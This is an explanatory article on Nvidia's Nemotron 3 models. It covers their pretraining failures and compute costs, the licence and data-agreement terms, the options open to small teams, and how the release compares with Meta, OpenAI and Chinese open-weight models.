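A test on Super measured accuracy on tasks, which matters more to users. Nvidia switched a copy to 8-bit at 19 trillion tokens and trained it to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but none of the test scores showed a lasting gain. Nvidia did find one side effect of 4-bit training. By the end of Super's pretraining, the gradients for 7% of its parameters were exactly zero, so those weights were receiving no signal to change. In an experiment with Nano, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as 16-bit training over the same trillion tokens. The zeros don't seem to have hurt Super's scores, but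 a team planning a much longer run should monitor them.

### Two failures in Ultra's pretraining

Ultra's training broke down twice. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes both failures in enough detail to help other developers, who could not get this information from the weights.

The first failure came at around 8 trillion tokens, when the loss began to rise instead of fall. Nvidia traced it to a change meant to save time by reducing the data sent between GPUs. It had started adding up the gradients for Ultra's output layer in 16-bit instead of 32-bit. The 16-bit format has only two or three significant digits, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives exactly 1.

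This mattered because Ultra learns to predict not only the next token but also the two after it, and each of these extra predictions counts for only 5% as much as the main one. Their gradients are therefore small, and they were effectively lost when summed in 16-bit. The loss for the more distant prediction started to spike before the main loss did, so it could have served as an early warning. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint and returned to 32-bit sums, and training recovered.

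The second failure, at around 16 trillion tokens, led Nvidia to cut the run to 20 trillion. Switching a copy of the run to 16-bit arithmetic did not stop the failure, so the 4-bit format was probably not the immediate cause, although earlier 4-bit training might have contributed. Lowering the learning rate early helped, whether Nvidia spread the reduction over 5 trillion tokens or 10 trillion, and Nvidia chose 5 trillion.

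Nvidia then looked for a cause and found two oddities. First, the router distributed tokens unevenly among the experts in the first mixture-of-experts layer. The busiest expert there handled 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while the figure in a typical layer stayed at about 1.2. Second, the values passed between early layers grew, shrank and settled down in Super, but in Ultra they started growing again at around 7.5 trillion tokens and showed large spikes at around 11 trillion.

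Nvidia doesn't claim that either oddity caused the failure, and both could be symptoms of something else. They are worth monitoring because they appeared trillions of tokens before the loss went up. Other researchers can't easily continue the investigation, because Nvidia's list of checkpoints doesn't include those from that part of the run.

The unexplained failure also matters to anyone who copies Ultra's settings, because Nvidia never showed that a model of this size can train stably at Ultra's peak learning rate for much more than 15 trillion tokens. A lab planning a longer run might prefer a lower peak and has good reason to save checkpoints often.

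### How much computing the pretraining takes

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Here, $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the software calculates how to change the weights.

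For Nano, this comes to 6 × 3.2 billion × 25 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Dividing that by the speed of a chip gives the chip time required. The H100, an Nvidia chip from before the Blackwell generation, is a convenient reference, and it is reasonable to assume that it performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in a well-tuned run.

| | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
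| H100-hours at 400 trillion operations a second | 330,000 | 1.25 million | 4.6 million |
| Days on 1,024 H100s at that speed | 14 | 51 | 187 |
| H100-hours at about 330 trillion a second | 410,000 | 1.5 million | 5.6 million |

The last row is included because 400 trillion operations a second is a little optimistic. Nvidia's *performance summary* lists 328 trillion for Nano and 334 trillion for Super, on H100s in 16-bit. The Ultra figure is based on an assumed similar speed. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, pretraining at these speeds would cost about $1.2 million for Nano, $4.6 million for Super and $17 million for Ultra.

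Nvidia's own runs would have taken a different number of GPU-hours, because it trained Super on B200s, a type of Blackwell chip, and used mostly 4-bit arithmetic for both Super and Ultra. Newer chips reduce GPU-hours substantially even without 4-bit arithmetic. In a second *performance summary*, Nvidia reports that each GB200 GPU processes 33,522 of Nano's tokens per second in 8-bit. At that rate, Nano's pretraining would take about 210,000 GPU-hours, half as many as on H100s.

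The estimates also leave out failed runs, experiments and the work of generating synthetic data. After the second failure, Nvidia had to repeat roughly 1 trillion tokens of Ultra's pretraining. Repeating that many tokens would take about 230,000 H100-hours at the faster speed, more than two thirds of the estimate for all of Nano.

SFT takes much less compute. Ultra's 70 billion tokens come to about 16,000 H100-hours by the same formula, which ignores some extra work from very long sequences. A smaller lab would have trouble getting enough GPUs at once, because Nvidia's SFT guide for Ultra, *Stage 1*, uses 384 machines with eight GPUs each by default.

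RL is harder to estimate because the model spends most of its time writing attempts, which uses GPUs less efficiently than training. In the online RL guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the student's main RL stage uses 256 machines with four GPUs each. 172 machines generate attempts, 64 train the model, and 20 run the environments and the models that judge answers. The student makes nearly 1.5 million attempts over about 178 steps.

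### What a small team can do

Fine-tuning is the most realistic option. LoRA, a common method, saves much of the memory by training a small set of additional weights and keeping the original ones fixed. For Ultra, Nvidia's *fine tune* guide has a version for four machines with eight H100s each, which is a small cluster for the field but still well beyond most university groups. Super and Nano need less, and Nvidia has tutorials on training both to turn questions into database queries. The repository also includes a calculator that estimates the GPUs, time and cost of a fine-tuning job.

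The second option is to rerun a small part of the training. Most of Nvidia's tests of new data used 100 billion tokens. Training Nano on that many would take about 1,650 H100-hours at the measured speed, or roughly a day on 64 GPUs. A hospital consortium could use a run this size to test whether a collection of medical texts improves Nano's answers to clinical questions. The consortium would have to start from the finished base model, and should train a second copy without the medical texts for comparison.

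Rerunning one of Ultra's RL stages is a much bigger job. The smallest teacher in the guide uses 256 GPUs by default. The software-repair teacher uses 512 and needs a separate packaged copy of the software for each of 7,816 tasks. The existing copies are for a different type of processor, so users have to rebuild them all, and Nvidia warns that some builds will fail.

Finally, a team can train its own small model with Nvidia's code and data. By the usual formula, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 420 H100-hours, and probably somewhat more in practice because small models tend to use GPUs less efficiently. Such a model is enough for comparing data mixtures or learning how the tools behave, though it wouldn't make a good assistant. Nvidia also provides "tiny" configurations and made-up data for teams that only want to check that the software works.

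### What people have built with the release

Nvidia itself has produced the most impressive results so far. It fine-tuned two versions of Ultra to solve difficult mathematics problems and find mistakes in proofs, and published them as *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-SFT* and *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-RL*. They were part of a group of models that together reached a gold-medal score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the score is little guide to how well either would do alone. Blakeman, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the training method in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*.

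Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* is more relevant to smaller labs, because it starts from Nano's published base model. With different post-training, it reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads. One of its developers, who won a gold medal at the 2015 mathematics olympiad, graded the solutions, so the marking was expert but not independent. The model also beat Nano on nearly every test, and Super on important mathematics and coding tests, with about a quarter of Super's active parameters. These results suggest that Nano's base model can do a lot more than the finished Nano, and Nvidia released the training data for others to try.

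In November, Nvidia (2026) published a worked example for scientists, using the newer Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The model receives a drug molecule and an enzyme and must predict what the enzyme turns the drug into. Nvidia turned a database of known reactions into an RL environment that scores each answer by how similar the predicted molecule is to the real one. According to the AI-generated summary at the top of the post, SFT improved accuracy by 12%, and RL by a further 17%. Many laboratories have a spreadsheet of experimental results they could use in the same way. However, the summary's link to the example code points to what looks like an internal Nvidia server.

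Outside Nvidia, Scale AI's safety training and Pongsasit's version of Nano both started from finished weights, as *slate 120b v1*, from Cadenza Labs, appears to have done. These projects show that people can adapt the models, but they don't test the pretraining recipes. To test those, another lab would have to train a base model, ideally of Nano's size, from scratch on the public data and report its scores so that others could compare them with Nvidia's.

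### Dependence on Nvidia hardware

The recipes are built around Nvidia's chips and software. Pretraining runs on Megatron-Bridge, Nvidia's library for training across many GPUs, and the 4-bit multiplications depend on cuBLAS, Nvidia's mathematics library. The packaged software comes from Nvidia's servers.

Even some Nvidia customers can't run all the recipes as written. The 4-bit format needs Blackwell chips, and *Nemotron 3 Super*, the Megatron-Bridge guide, specifies at least 64 B200s. Owners of H100s can pretrain in 16-bit instead, at a higher cost. Ultra's RL guide is written for the GB200, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with Arm processors, so users have to rebuild the software-repair tasks.

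A lab with AMD chips or Google's TPUs would probably have to replace much of the training code. It could still use the datasets, the mixture weights, the learning rates and the account of Ultra's failures, none of which depend on a particular chip. The 4-bit results would be less useful, because a different low-precision format might need different exceptions.

Nvidia benefits because a lab that adopts the recipes has a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. In the Vera Rubin post, Nvidia uses Ultra's post-training as the example workload to argue that the new chips offer better value.

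## What the licences allow

Nvidia licenses Nemotron 3's weights, data and code separately, on very different terms. Anyone can use the three models commercially and share them. Users can train models on the main web data but can't share it, and Nvidia can withdraw it with 30 days' notice.

| | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | OpenMDW-1.1 |
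| Recipe code | Apache-2.0 | Apache-2.0 | Apache-2.0 |
| Web data | NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training | Same | Same |
| Code data | NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training | Same | Same, with CC-BY-4.0 for the newest part |
| Post-training data | Mostly CC-BY-4.0 | Mostly CC-BY-4.0 | Mostly CC-BY-4.0 |

The recipe code has the simplest terms. It is released under Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use and modification and includes a patent licence, so a company can build the recipes into a closed product. Anyone who redistributes the code has to keep the notices and state what they changed. If someone runs the recipes on Nvidia's data, the data's own terms still apply.

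The Nemotron 3.5 models also use OpenMDW-1.1, as the model card for Lightning shows (Nvidia, 2026). Nano Omni has its own licence, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which is almost identical to the licence for Nano and Super (Nvidia, 2026). A few smaller Nemotron models, including two for document search, don't allow commercial use, so users should check the page of the exact model they download.

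These licences apply to the downloaded weights. Nvidia's free hosted trial has separate terms, and its ready-made deployment packages, called NIM, need a paid licence.

### Which licence covers Nano and Super

The model cards for Nano and Super both list the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License, not OpenMDW, and Nvidia confirmed in August 2026 that it hadn't relicensed either model retroactively.

Super may have changed licence once before that. *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*, a summary of a Reddit thread, reports that Nvidia dropped several terms that users disliked. A Reddit post by JockY identifies the earlier text as the NVIDIA Open Model License. Neither source is strong, and Super's card on Nvidia's site, dated the day of release, already names the newer licence. Nvidia may have edited the card later without changing the date, or the copy on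 Hugging Face may have named a different licence at first. The summary wrongly reports that Nvidia removed the attribution requirements, as the newer licence still has some.

The older text still matters to people who use early copies, or models built from them, because these may come with the old licence.

Saving a dated copy of the licence with the weights is worthwhile because the repositories for Nano, Super and Ultra only link to its text on another site. That text could change without the change appearing in the repository's history. Nvidia includes the full text only with Lightning.

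### How the three texts compare

| | NVIDIA Open Model License (October 2025) | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License (December 2025) | OpenMDW-1.1 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modifying and redistributing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What must accompany a copy | The licence and a notice crediting Nvidia | The licence, existing notices, and a notice crediting Nvidia if the download has a NOTICE file | The licence and existing notices |
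| Outputs | Nvidia claims no ownership | Nvidia claims no ownership | No restrictions or obligations |
| Weakening a safety guardrail | Ends the licence unless the user adds a similar one | No condition | No condition |
| Lawsuits that end the licence | Claims that the model, or a version derived from it, infringes a patent or copyright | Claims that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright | Claims that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first |
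| Withdrawal | Revocable on stated grounds | Irrevocable | Not addressed |
| Claims by third parties | User covers Nvidia's costs | User covers Nvidia's costs | No such duty |

The guardrail condition is the biggest practical difference. Under the older licence, a safety researcher who trained a model to stop refusing requests, to study how refusals work, could automatically lose all rights to it. That licence also required users to follow Nvidia's "Trustworthy AI" terms, and let Nvidia update the agreement to comply with laws and regulations (Nvidia, 2025). Users then had to accept the new version or stop using the model. The Reddit summary's complaint about "rug-pull" clauses probably refers to these powers. Neither newer text contains them.

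All three licences end if the user brings certain kinds of lawsuit, but the kinds differ. Suppose that a newspaper uses Super to tag its archive, then sues a rival whose Super-based chatbot prints long passages from its articles. The newspaper would lose its licence for Super, because the clause in that licence (Nvidia, 2025) covers claims about outputs, against anyone. If both companies used Ultra, the newspaper would have a better chance of keeping its licence, because the clause in Ultra's licence, OpenMDW, covers only claims that the model materials infringe. OpenMDW also protects people who sue in response to a similar suit against them. The two Nvidia licences have no such exception and explicitly include counterclaims.

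OpenMDW is also clearer about patents, because it grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. The licence for Super lists copying, modifying, displaying, performing, sublicensing and distributing, which are typical rights of a copyright owner, but doesn't explicitly grant a patent licence. It also says that Nvidia's models are "commercially usable", so a patent claim against an ordinary user of Super would be hard to justify. A company with a lot at stake might still want written confirmation from Nvidia.

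Super's licence also requires users to indemnify Nvidia. If a third party makes a claim against Nvidia because of how a company used or distributed Super, including a claim about Super's outputs, the company has to cover the cost. OpenMDW has no such clause. However, Super's licence is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable, while OpenMDW's text contains neither word.

### Who wrote OpenMDW, and why

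OpenMDW stands for Open Model, Data & Weights. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched it with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025 and released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026, a week before Ultra came out (Linux Foundation, 2026). *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, a post on Hugging Face, lists Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft among the collaborators.

OpenMDW was meant to fix a mismatch between models and software licences. A model release can include weights, software, documentation and data, and different kinds of legal rights can apply to each. In *For Approval*, the foundation's request for Open Source Initiative approval, Dolan (2026) says that existing software licences may not clearly cover all of these and generally don't address outputs. Academic researchers also found it hard to decide which licence to attach to which part. OpenMDW gives them one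 short licence for everything.

OpenMDW doesn't require developers to publish every part of a model. According to the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, the licence applies only to what the developer distributes under it, and other licences on existing material remain in force. Ultra's licence therefore doesn't cover the training data, which Nvidia distributes separately under its own terms.

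The only substantive change in version 1.1 extended the lawsuit clause from patent claims to copyright claims as well. The foundation made the change after feedback from corporate lawyers. A contributor to the *For Approval* discussion who was at IBM during the SCO litigation defends it. SCO kept distributing the Linux kernel while claiming that the kernel infringed its rights, and the contributor argues that nobody should be able to attack a work as unlawful and keep exploiting it.

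Chestek (2026), a lawyer, raises a more serious problem in *For Approval*, her reply to the request. OpenMDW makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model materials. She thinks this may be a duty, and that a user who breached it could lose the licence. Nobody can clear the rights in trillions of tokens of training text, especially when the developer hasn't disclosed what the text is. She worries that a developer sued over a customer's use could end the customer's licence to limit its own liability.

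The paragraph appears in a series of disclaimers, so a court might well treat it as one too. But the whole licence is conditional on the user's compliance, and nothing in the text rules out Chestek's reading. The foundation could remove the doubt by stating that failing to clear rights doesn't end the licence. Until it does, a company that depends heavily on Ultra should ask a lawyer about this paragraph.

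### The terms of the data

The restrictive data agreement covers about 90% of the pretraining tokens that Nvidia published. Most of the remaining datasets have Creative Commons licences. CC-BY lets anyone copy, change, share and sell the material if they give credit, while CC-BY-NC prohibits commercial use.

| Datasets | Licence | Can users share the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-v2 and v2.1, CC-Math-v1, CC-Code-v1, Pretraining-Code-v1 and v2 | NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training | No |
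| Pretraining-Code-v3 | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes, but it is only a list of references |
| Specialized-v1.2 | Mostly CC-BY-4.0, some CC-BY-2.0 | Yes, with credit |
| Most SFT and RL datasets | CC-BY-4.0; a few also have CC-BY-SA-4.0, ODC-BY, Apache-2.0 or MIT terms | Yes, on the terms of each dataset |
| Nemotron-ClimbMix | CC-BY-NC-4.0 | Yes, non-commercially |

A company that plans to sell its model should leave out ClimbMix. Companies could miss this because Nvidia recommends ClimbMix as one of four starting datasets for pretraining a base model.

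In the data agreement, Nvidia (2025) provides the data "solely for the purpose of internal training" of the user's own models. "Internal" describes the training and doesn't prevent the user from selling or publishing the result. On the card for Nemotron-CC-v2, Nvidia explains that people can use the data to train any model, including one that they release under a proprietary or open-source licence. The agreement also gives them ownership of the models they train. But they can't:

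- share the data, or any part of it, with others
- store or use it for any other purpose
- use it in a way that would make it subject to an open-source licence
- use it to identify individuals
- publish evaluations or test results about the data without Nvidia's written consent

The last condition has an exception for results about the user's own models, so a university could report how well a model it trained on Nemotron-CC-v2.1 did on a science test. It would probably need Nvidia's consent to report how many leaked test questions the dataset contains. The condition doesn't apply to the task-seeded questions in Specialized-v1.2, so researchers can search those for GPQA questions and publish what they find.

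On the dataset card, Nvidia also allows evaluation and calls the licence by three different names. Users should go by the agreement, since it has a clause that overrides other communications on the same subject.

Applicants must accept the agreement and get Nvidia's approval. Nvidia decides on each request manually, and the access page lists no criteria. It turned down requests from Crepaldi, who wanted to train language models and analyse data quality. Analysing data quality may not fit the agreement, but Nvidia hasn't given a reason for the refusals in the public discussion.

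Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The user then has 14 days to stop using the data and delete it, apart from archive copies required by law. The agreement ends immediately if the user breaches it or takes part in legal proceedings against Nvidia over the data. The user keeps any models already trained.

### Rights in web pages and synthetic text

Nvidia doesn't hold the rights in most of the web pages it collected, so it can license only its own contribution to the datasets, such as its selection of pages and the labels it added. In the data agreement, Nvidia states that it grants no rights to copyrighted material in the datasets and makes users responsible for using that material lawfully.

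Nvidia argues that training doesn't need the blogger's permission. Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, but anyone can use the facts and ideas themselves. Nvidia also says training is covered by fair use, an exception in US copyright law, because it transforms the original work. This is why the agreement limits users to training with "facts and ideas". Nvidia also forbids them to share or display the text, to try to keep them within fair use.

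The argument may be right, but Chestek points out that nobody yet knows whether training on copyrighted material is lawful. Teams outside the US also need a legal basis in their own country. If the blogger sued a team over its training, the team couldn't rely on Nvidia's agreement as permission. The team would also have to cover Nvidia's costs if its actions led the blogger to make a claim against Nvidia.

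Nvidia tags Code-v3 as CC-BY-4.0, but the licence covers only the dataset's list of references to source files, not the files themselves. Each file keeps the licence its programmer chose, so users who want to redistribute the files have to look up those terms.

Rewriting a page with a language model reduces the copyright risk but doesn't eliminate it. Questions about yeast generated from a post on sourdough might use only the post's facts, which copyright doesn't protect. A paraphrase that follows the original sentence by sentence could still infringe. Nemotron-CC contains both kinds of text, and Nvidia's agreement puts the risk on the user.

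The licences of the models that generated the synthetic text may also matter. On the Nemotron-CC-v2 card, Nvidia warns that anyone who distributes a model trained on the data may have to meet requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. The risk looks small for that dataset, because its synthetic text was generated only by Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both released under Apache-2.0, which doesn't restrict outputs. The warning probably concerns several other datasets described on the same card, which used more models.

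It isn't clear whether such terms bind people who only download the text. Nvidia accepted DeepSeek's licence when it ran DeepSeek's model, but someone who later uses the dataset may never have seen that licence. Nvidia seems to take the issue seriously in its own releases. Nano's card includes the words "Improved using Qwen", the kind of credit that some Qwen licences require.

Developers can avoid the question by filtering the data. In Specialized-v1.2, Nvidia's warning about DeepSeek applies to 6.8 billion of about 42 billion tokens, and every record lists its licence and the models that generated it. The few post-training sets generated by closed models such as GPT-5.5 deserve particular care, because their providers often forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models.

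### Selling a fine-tuned Super

Under Super's licence, a software company can fine-tune the model to process insurance claims, sell the result, and set its own terms for its modifications. If customers receive the weights, the company has to include Nvidia's licence and keep the existing notices. If they only use the model over the internet, these conditions probably don't apply, because the company isn't distributing the weights.

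The software company must indemnify Nvidia in both cases. If an insurer's customer brought a claim against Nvidia over a wrongly rejected payment, for instance, the software company would have to cover it. The company should include this risk in its insurance and customer contracts. It can describe the product as based on Nemotron 3 Super, but would need permission to use Nemotron as its own brand.

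Nvidia doesn't charge for the weights. Running Nemotron 3 Super through Nvidia's paid NIM package costs $4,500 per GPU per year at list price, or $36,000 a year for the eight H100s that Nvidia gives as the minimum. Free software such as vLLM can also run the model.

### Republishing part of the web data

The data agreement for Nemotron-CC-v2 doesn't allow users to share the data, and it has no exception for research or small extracts. For example, a university that selected the dataset's medical pages couldn't publish them for other researchers or send them to a partner university. The partner would have to apply for access itself.

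The university could publish its filtering code, which other approved users could run on their own copies. It could also train a classifier to recognise medical pages and publish it, because the agreement gives the university ownership of models trained on the data. Publishing a list of the selected pages is riskier, since the agreement covers "any portions" of a dataset and the list might count as a portion.

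If the university needs to share the text itself, it could run a similar filter on Common Crawl's original snapshots. Nvidia's agreement wouldn't apply to the snapshots, but the website owners' rights and Common Crawl's terms would. Other researchers could then use the result without Nvidia's approval, although this would take more work.

### Training a competing model

A lab can use Nvidia's data to train a model that competes with Nemotron, because the data agreement doesn't forbid it, and the lab would own the model. It could also train the model on Ultra's outputs, because OpenMDW places no conditions on them.

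The lab's main risk is losing the data. Nvidia can refuse access or give notice during a training run, after which the lab would have at most 44 days before it had to stop using the data. On 1,024 H100s, pretraining a model like Nano takes about two weeks, so that run could finish. A model like Super takes about 51 days and one like Ultra about 187, so notice early in either run would leave the lab with a partly trained model and without a large part of its data mixture. Nvidia has an obvious reason to keep outside developers' trust, and there is no public sign that it has ended anyone's agreement this way. A lab spending millions of dollars on a run should still ask for a longer notice period in writing.

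The lab also couldn't publish the web data as part of its training corpus. Anyone who wanted to repeat its work would need Nvidia's approval too.

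## How the release compares with those of Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese labs

Nvidia publishes far more of its training material than Meta, OpenAI or the leading Chinese labs, which mostly release weights without the data. But some of those labs' models are stronger than Nemotron 3 Ultra, and several have simpler licences. People who only want to run a model usually don't need the training data, so they are often better off with a rival model.

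### What each developer publishes

The table lists the parts of eight releases. Its models from the Chinese labs date from 2025, and Nvidia compared its own base models with four of them. All five labs have since released newer models, sometimes on different terms, so users should check the terms on the page of the version they download.

| Model | Final weights | Base model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Recipe | Technical report | Licence for the weights |
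|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | Yes | Roughly three quarters | Much of it | Yes, with gaps | Yes | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | Yes | None announced | No | No | Fine-tuning code only | Model card | Muse Model License |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | No | No | No | Fine-tuning examples only | Model card | Apache-2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | MIT |
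| Alibaba Qwen3 | Yes | For some sizes | No | No | No | Yes | Apache-2.0 |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Modified MIT |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | RL software only | Yes | MIT |
| MiniMax-M1 | Yes | No | No | Some logic puzzles | No | Yes | Apache-2.0 |

Nvidia differs most from the other labs in releasing training data and recipes, which is much less common than releasing base models. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia says its base model is significantly more accurate than those of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Mistral Large 3. Nvidia ran that comparison itself, and the many exam-style questions in its pretraining data probably helped its model score well.

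*Nemotron 3 Nano* notes that OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B without a base model. This limits what people can do with the release. A lab that wants to improve the model's Swedish has to start from a finished assistant, and long training on plain Swedish text could weaken its ability to follow instructions and use tools. With Ultra or GLM-4.5, the lab can train the base model on Swedish first and then do the post-training.

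### Meta's return to open weights

Meta still releases weights, but not those of its strongest model. It became known for its downloadable Llama models but kept its first Muse model closed in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it distilled from the larger Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Glimmer has an Apache-2.0 licence, which Willison's *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

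Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, so it is about one and a half times the size of Ultra but uses less computation per token. It also accepts images and audio, while Ultra handles only text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows it running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes.

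The announcement covers weights, test results, safety and software for running the model. It doesn't mention training data or a downloadable base model, although Muse Spark Open shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people who download it will run it without the filters that Meta can put around its own service. Developers can train it further with Meta's TorchTitan software, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

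Its licence is more restrictive than Ultra's. Meta describes "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", which suggests that some developers don't qualify. A company would need to check whether it does before building a product. Ultra and Glimmer have no such limit.

### OpenAI's single release

OpenAI released GPT-OSS in two sizes on 5 August 2025 and doesn't appear to have replaced it. OpenAI's list of releases for late September to early November 2026 has several GPT-6 models but no downloadable successor. In June 2026, independent testers were still using GPT-OSS-120B to represent OpenAI in comparisons of open models.

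OpenAI describes the post-training only in outline, as SFT followed by a large amount of RL, similar to the process for its closed model o4-mini. To repeat it, other developers would need to know what the tasks were, how OpenAI scored them and how many attempts the model made. Nvidia gives all of these details for at least some of its own stages.

For many companies, GPT-OSS is still easier to adopt than Nemotron 3 Super, the Nvidia model closest to it in size. Corporate lawyers already know its Apache-2.0 licence, which doesn't require users to cover OpenAI's legal costs. The 120B version of GPT-OSS also fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

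### Detailed methods from China, without the data

The Chinese labs' technical reports often describe training in as much detail as Nvidia's do. One example is DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek's report describes the learning rate schedule in enough detail for another lab to copy it. DeepSeek raised the rate to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, held it there until the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, then lowered it to a tenth of that over the next 4.3 trillion. The report also covers the batch sizes, the 8-bit arithmetic and how DeepSeek divided the work among its GPUs.

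DeepSeek published enough numbers for outsiders to check how much computing V3's pretraining took. It reports 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each GPU, close to what Nvidia measured for Nano and Super on H100s. The reported hours are therefore plausible, which matters because many people doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 so cheaply.

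The report is much vaguer about the training text. DeepSeek says it increased the share of mathematics and programming and added languages other than English and Chinese, but it doesn't list the sources or give their shares. A lab that copied every setting would still have to collect 14.8 trillion tokens of its own. If its model did worse than DeepSeek's, the lab couldn't tell whether the data or a mistake in the code was responsible.

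Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has the same gap for rephrased text, an area where Nvidia published a great deal. Moonshot tested whether rewriting a text works better than repeating it. A model that saw the original text ten times scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, while one that saw ten different rewritten versions once each scored 28.9%. This independently supports Nvidia's decision to rephrase so many web pages. But Moonshot did not release its rewritten text, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to produce their own. With Nemotron-CC, approved users can compare existing original and rephrased pages.

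### What the extra material is good for

Developers who have only a model's weights can run it, fine-tune it, study its internal workings, or use its answers to train another model, as Nvidia did with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. Nemotron 3's advantage is in work that depends on knowing what data the model was trained on.

One such case is adding knowledge to a base model. If a publisher trains a model on several billion tokens of Swedish law, the model will learn the law but may get worse at mathematics and English, because the new training overwrites some of what it knew. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training text. A publisher using Ultra can mix in much of the text that Nvidia used, if Nvidia approves its request for the web data, whereas one using Kimi K2 has to choose a substitute that may not be similar enough.

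Published training data can also help users find where an error came from. If Nano keeps giving the wrong dose for a medicine, a hospital can search the published text for that dose. It may turn up in a web page, a rephrased page or a synthetic answer, and the fix depends on which. The hospital could check whether other sources have copied a web page's mistake, or look for more errors by the teacher model that wrote a synthetic answer. If GPT-OSS makes the mistake, the hospital can correct the answer by fine-tuning but can't search the training data for the cause.

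Researchers can also use the released data to test guesses about why models behave as they do. Someone who suspects that synthetic text makes models more confident could train two small models, one on the original pages in Nemotron-CC and one on the rephrased versions, and compare how often each outputs "I don't know". They couldn't do this with DeepSeek's corpus, because DeepSeek hasn't released it.

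Users can combine Nvidia's data with another developer's weights, because much of the post-training data has a CC-BY licence and NeMo Gym can run other models. A team that prefers Muse Spark Open or a DeepSeek model can fine-tune it on Nvidia's software-repair examples or train it in Nvidia's environments. This may be the most valuable use of the release for teams that want the strongest model, since Nvidia's own weights are not the best available.

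### Independent scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into its Intelligence Index. The table takes scores from two of the company's posts, *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (June 2026). Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in both, so scores from the two posts should be comparable.

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Index score |
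|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | No | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Yes | 54 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | Yes | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Yes | 52 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Yes | 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Yes | 39 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | Yes | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | Yes | 33 |

When it came out, Ultra scored almost nine points higher than any other American model with downloadable weights, and about six points lower than the best Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia to test Ultra before the release, but it did its own measuring, and ranking Ultra behind three Chinese models doesn't suggest bias in Nvidia's favour. Ultra's score of 47.7 is for the 4-bit weights. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* gives the full-precision version 48.2, so the smaller download scores almost as well.

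Super does less well, scoring three points below Gemma 4 31B, which has about a quarter as many total parameters and so needs much less memory. But Super uses only 12 billion parameters per token, so it should cost less to run for a company with enough memory and many users.

These scores predate October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests and introduced a new scale. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, then led with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. That score can't be compared with Ultra's 48 from June, because the new tests are harder and measure different things.

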